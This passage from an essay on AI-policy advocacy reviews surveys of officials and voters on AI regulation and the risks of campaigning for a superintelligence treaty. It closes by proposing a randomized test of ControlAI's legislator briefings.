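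If the pattern holds for legislators, many are open to persuasion, since most know little about AI. But people who change their minds easily may change them back. A newcomer who heard Schmidt or Becker for an hour might lower their estimate by as much, and legislators hear from the industry far more often than from Soares. Kestin and Soares measured opinions only once, right after the event, so the change might not have lasted a week. They also didn't ask about policy, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous may still prefer that their own country build it first.

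### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Politicians' views can change substantially without a campaign to persuade them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and again in 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%.

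| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |

The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT is a likely reason, though Hatz and colleagues cannot prove it. The increase is larger than most campaigns could expect to achieve. People seem to take AI more seriously once they have used it or seen what it can do.

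These figures are three to four years old and come from officials who have no say over treaties. Most of the policies they supported concerned privacy, retraining and fairness. Larger majorities expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) than to threaten democracy (53%). More than half said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI. If members of Congress felt the same way, they might welcome briefings, and might support regulation in general without having a view on any particular law.

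### What voters want

Legislators listen to experts more readily if voters seem to agree with the experts. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This made it possible to measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

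Safety mattered most to people across the seven countries, who chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. They also preferred international to national rules, but only by roughly three percentage points. That gap was wider for military AI than for AI at work or in policing.

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. International regulation therefore appeals least to the public in the two countries that a treaty most needs. But respondents in every country supported regulating AI and gave even their less preferred designs fairly good ratings, so this is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. An American president could probably sign an agreement without defying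 public opinion, but would not be responding to public demand for one.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, which should help anyone trying to build support in both parties. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. Most legislators belong to that group, so they may underestimate how cautious their voters are.

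Nobody in the experiment had to weigh a treaty against its drawbacks, and the same is true of most polls. In the YouGov research that ControlAI commissioned, 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. The question mentioned a benefit but no drawbacks, and fewer people would probably have agreed if it had mentioned losing investment or falling behind China.

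The closest thing to a poll on a ban is still the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. No one seems to have published a poll asking voters about a binding treaty with foreign inspectors, let alone one in which voters were told what it would cost.

Answers also vary a lot depending on who is asked. In 2023, YouGov asked American voters about that year's statement on extinction, and 70% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording in 2024. A campaigner and an opponent could each cite a true figure to a senator as evidence of what the public thinks.

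Even real support may not affect votes, because people can favour a policy without caring enough to choose a candidate because of it. The NBC exit poll from November 2026 suggests this may be changing, but its question about AI and data centres combined concerns about superintelligence with concerns about electricity bills and noise. A legislator could satisfy many of those voters by blocking a local data centre.

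### What advocacy can cost

Public disagreement among experts gives legislators a reason to wait. When Schmidt contradicts Soares, or Atkinson tells a worried congressman that AI won't kill people, a legislator who would rather avoid the subject can say that the science isn't settled. Campaigners can't hide the disagreement, because legislators will hear about it from lobbyists. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to figures García Martínez quotes. She advises campaigners to give every party the same honest message, so that nobody catches them changing it.

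Warnings that set a deadline are particularly risky. If Congress has done nothing by the autumn of 2027 and AI is still under control, opponents will quote Hinton's "maybe a year" against later warnings. Few people will remember that he hedged the estimate and meant the time left to act, not the date of a disaster. A warning that describes what to watch for, such as AI systems doing most AI research, would hold up better.

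The choice of host can also make a warning seem partisan. Sanders has more influence over progressive Democrats than almost anyone, but his name on the invitation may have kept Republicans away from Hinton's briefing. ControlAI has avoided this problem in Britain by recruiting from every party. The assessment of its work illustrates the risk of relying on one party with the Conservative Environment Network, which took years to build a group of more than 130 MPs and fell to 49 after the 2024 election, when many Conservatives lost their seats. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, so it would need Republican support even if every Democrat voted for it.

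The strongest message seems to attract the narrowest support. Senators of both parties were willing to work on the risk of AI helping people build biological weapons, but far fewer will talk about banning superintelligence. Campaigners who start with biological weapons may gain allies and experience, though they may also leave legislators thinking they have dealt with the risks of AI.

People could also tire of repeated warnings. Scientists and company heads have been warning of extinction since at least 2023, and each year without a catastrophe makes the next statement easier to ignore. The British figures are limited evidence against this, because a larger share of parliamentarians signed in the later meetings than in the first ones, but most were hearing the argument for the first time. Fatigue would show up among people who had heard it repeatedly, and ControlAI has published no comparable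 figures on them.

### What remains untested

None of this research compares legislators who had a briefing with similar legislators who did not. None of it follows anyone from a briefing to a vote on a binding limit, partly because there have been no such votes. The Harvard survey measured beliefs about danger, and Lundgren and Tallberg measured preferences between invented rules. Neither shows whether a senator who accepts the danger will support inspections in American data centres. Nearly all the evidence on persuasion comes from Britain and the United States. In China, where the legislature would approve whatever Xi Jinping wanted, the people to persuade are a small number of Party leaders, and outsiders know little about which scientists they listen to.

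ControlAI could answer part of the question with a fairly inexpensive experiment. It could list 200 parliamentarians it has not yet contacted, invite a random half to briefings now and the other half six months later, and compare what the two groups did before the second was briefed. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second signed the statement, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. ControlAI could also count the questions each group asked ministers and the amendments it sponsored, which require more commitment from a politician than a signature does. The six-month delay would be awkward for people who think time is short, but with about three advisers ControlAI can't brief everyone at once anyway.
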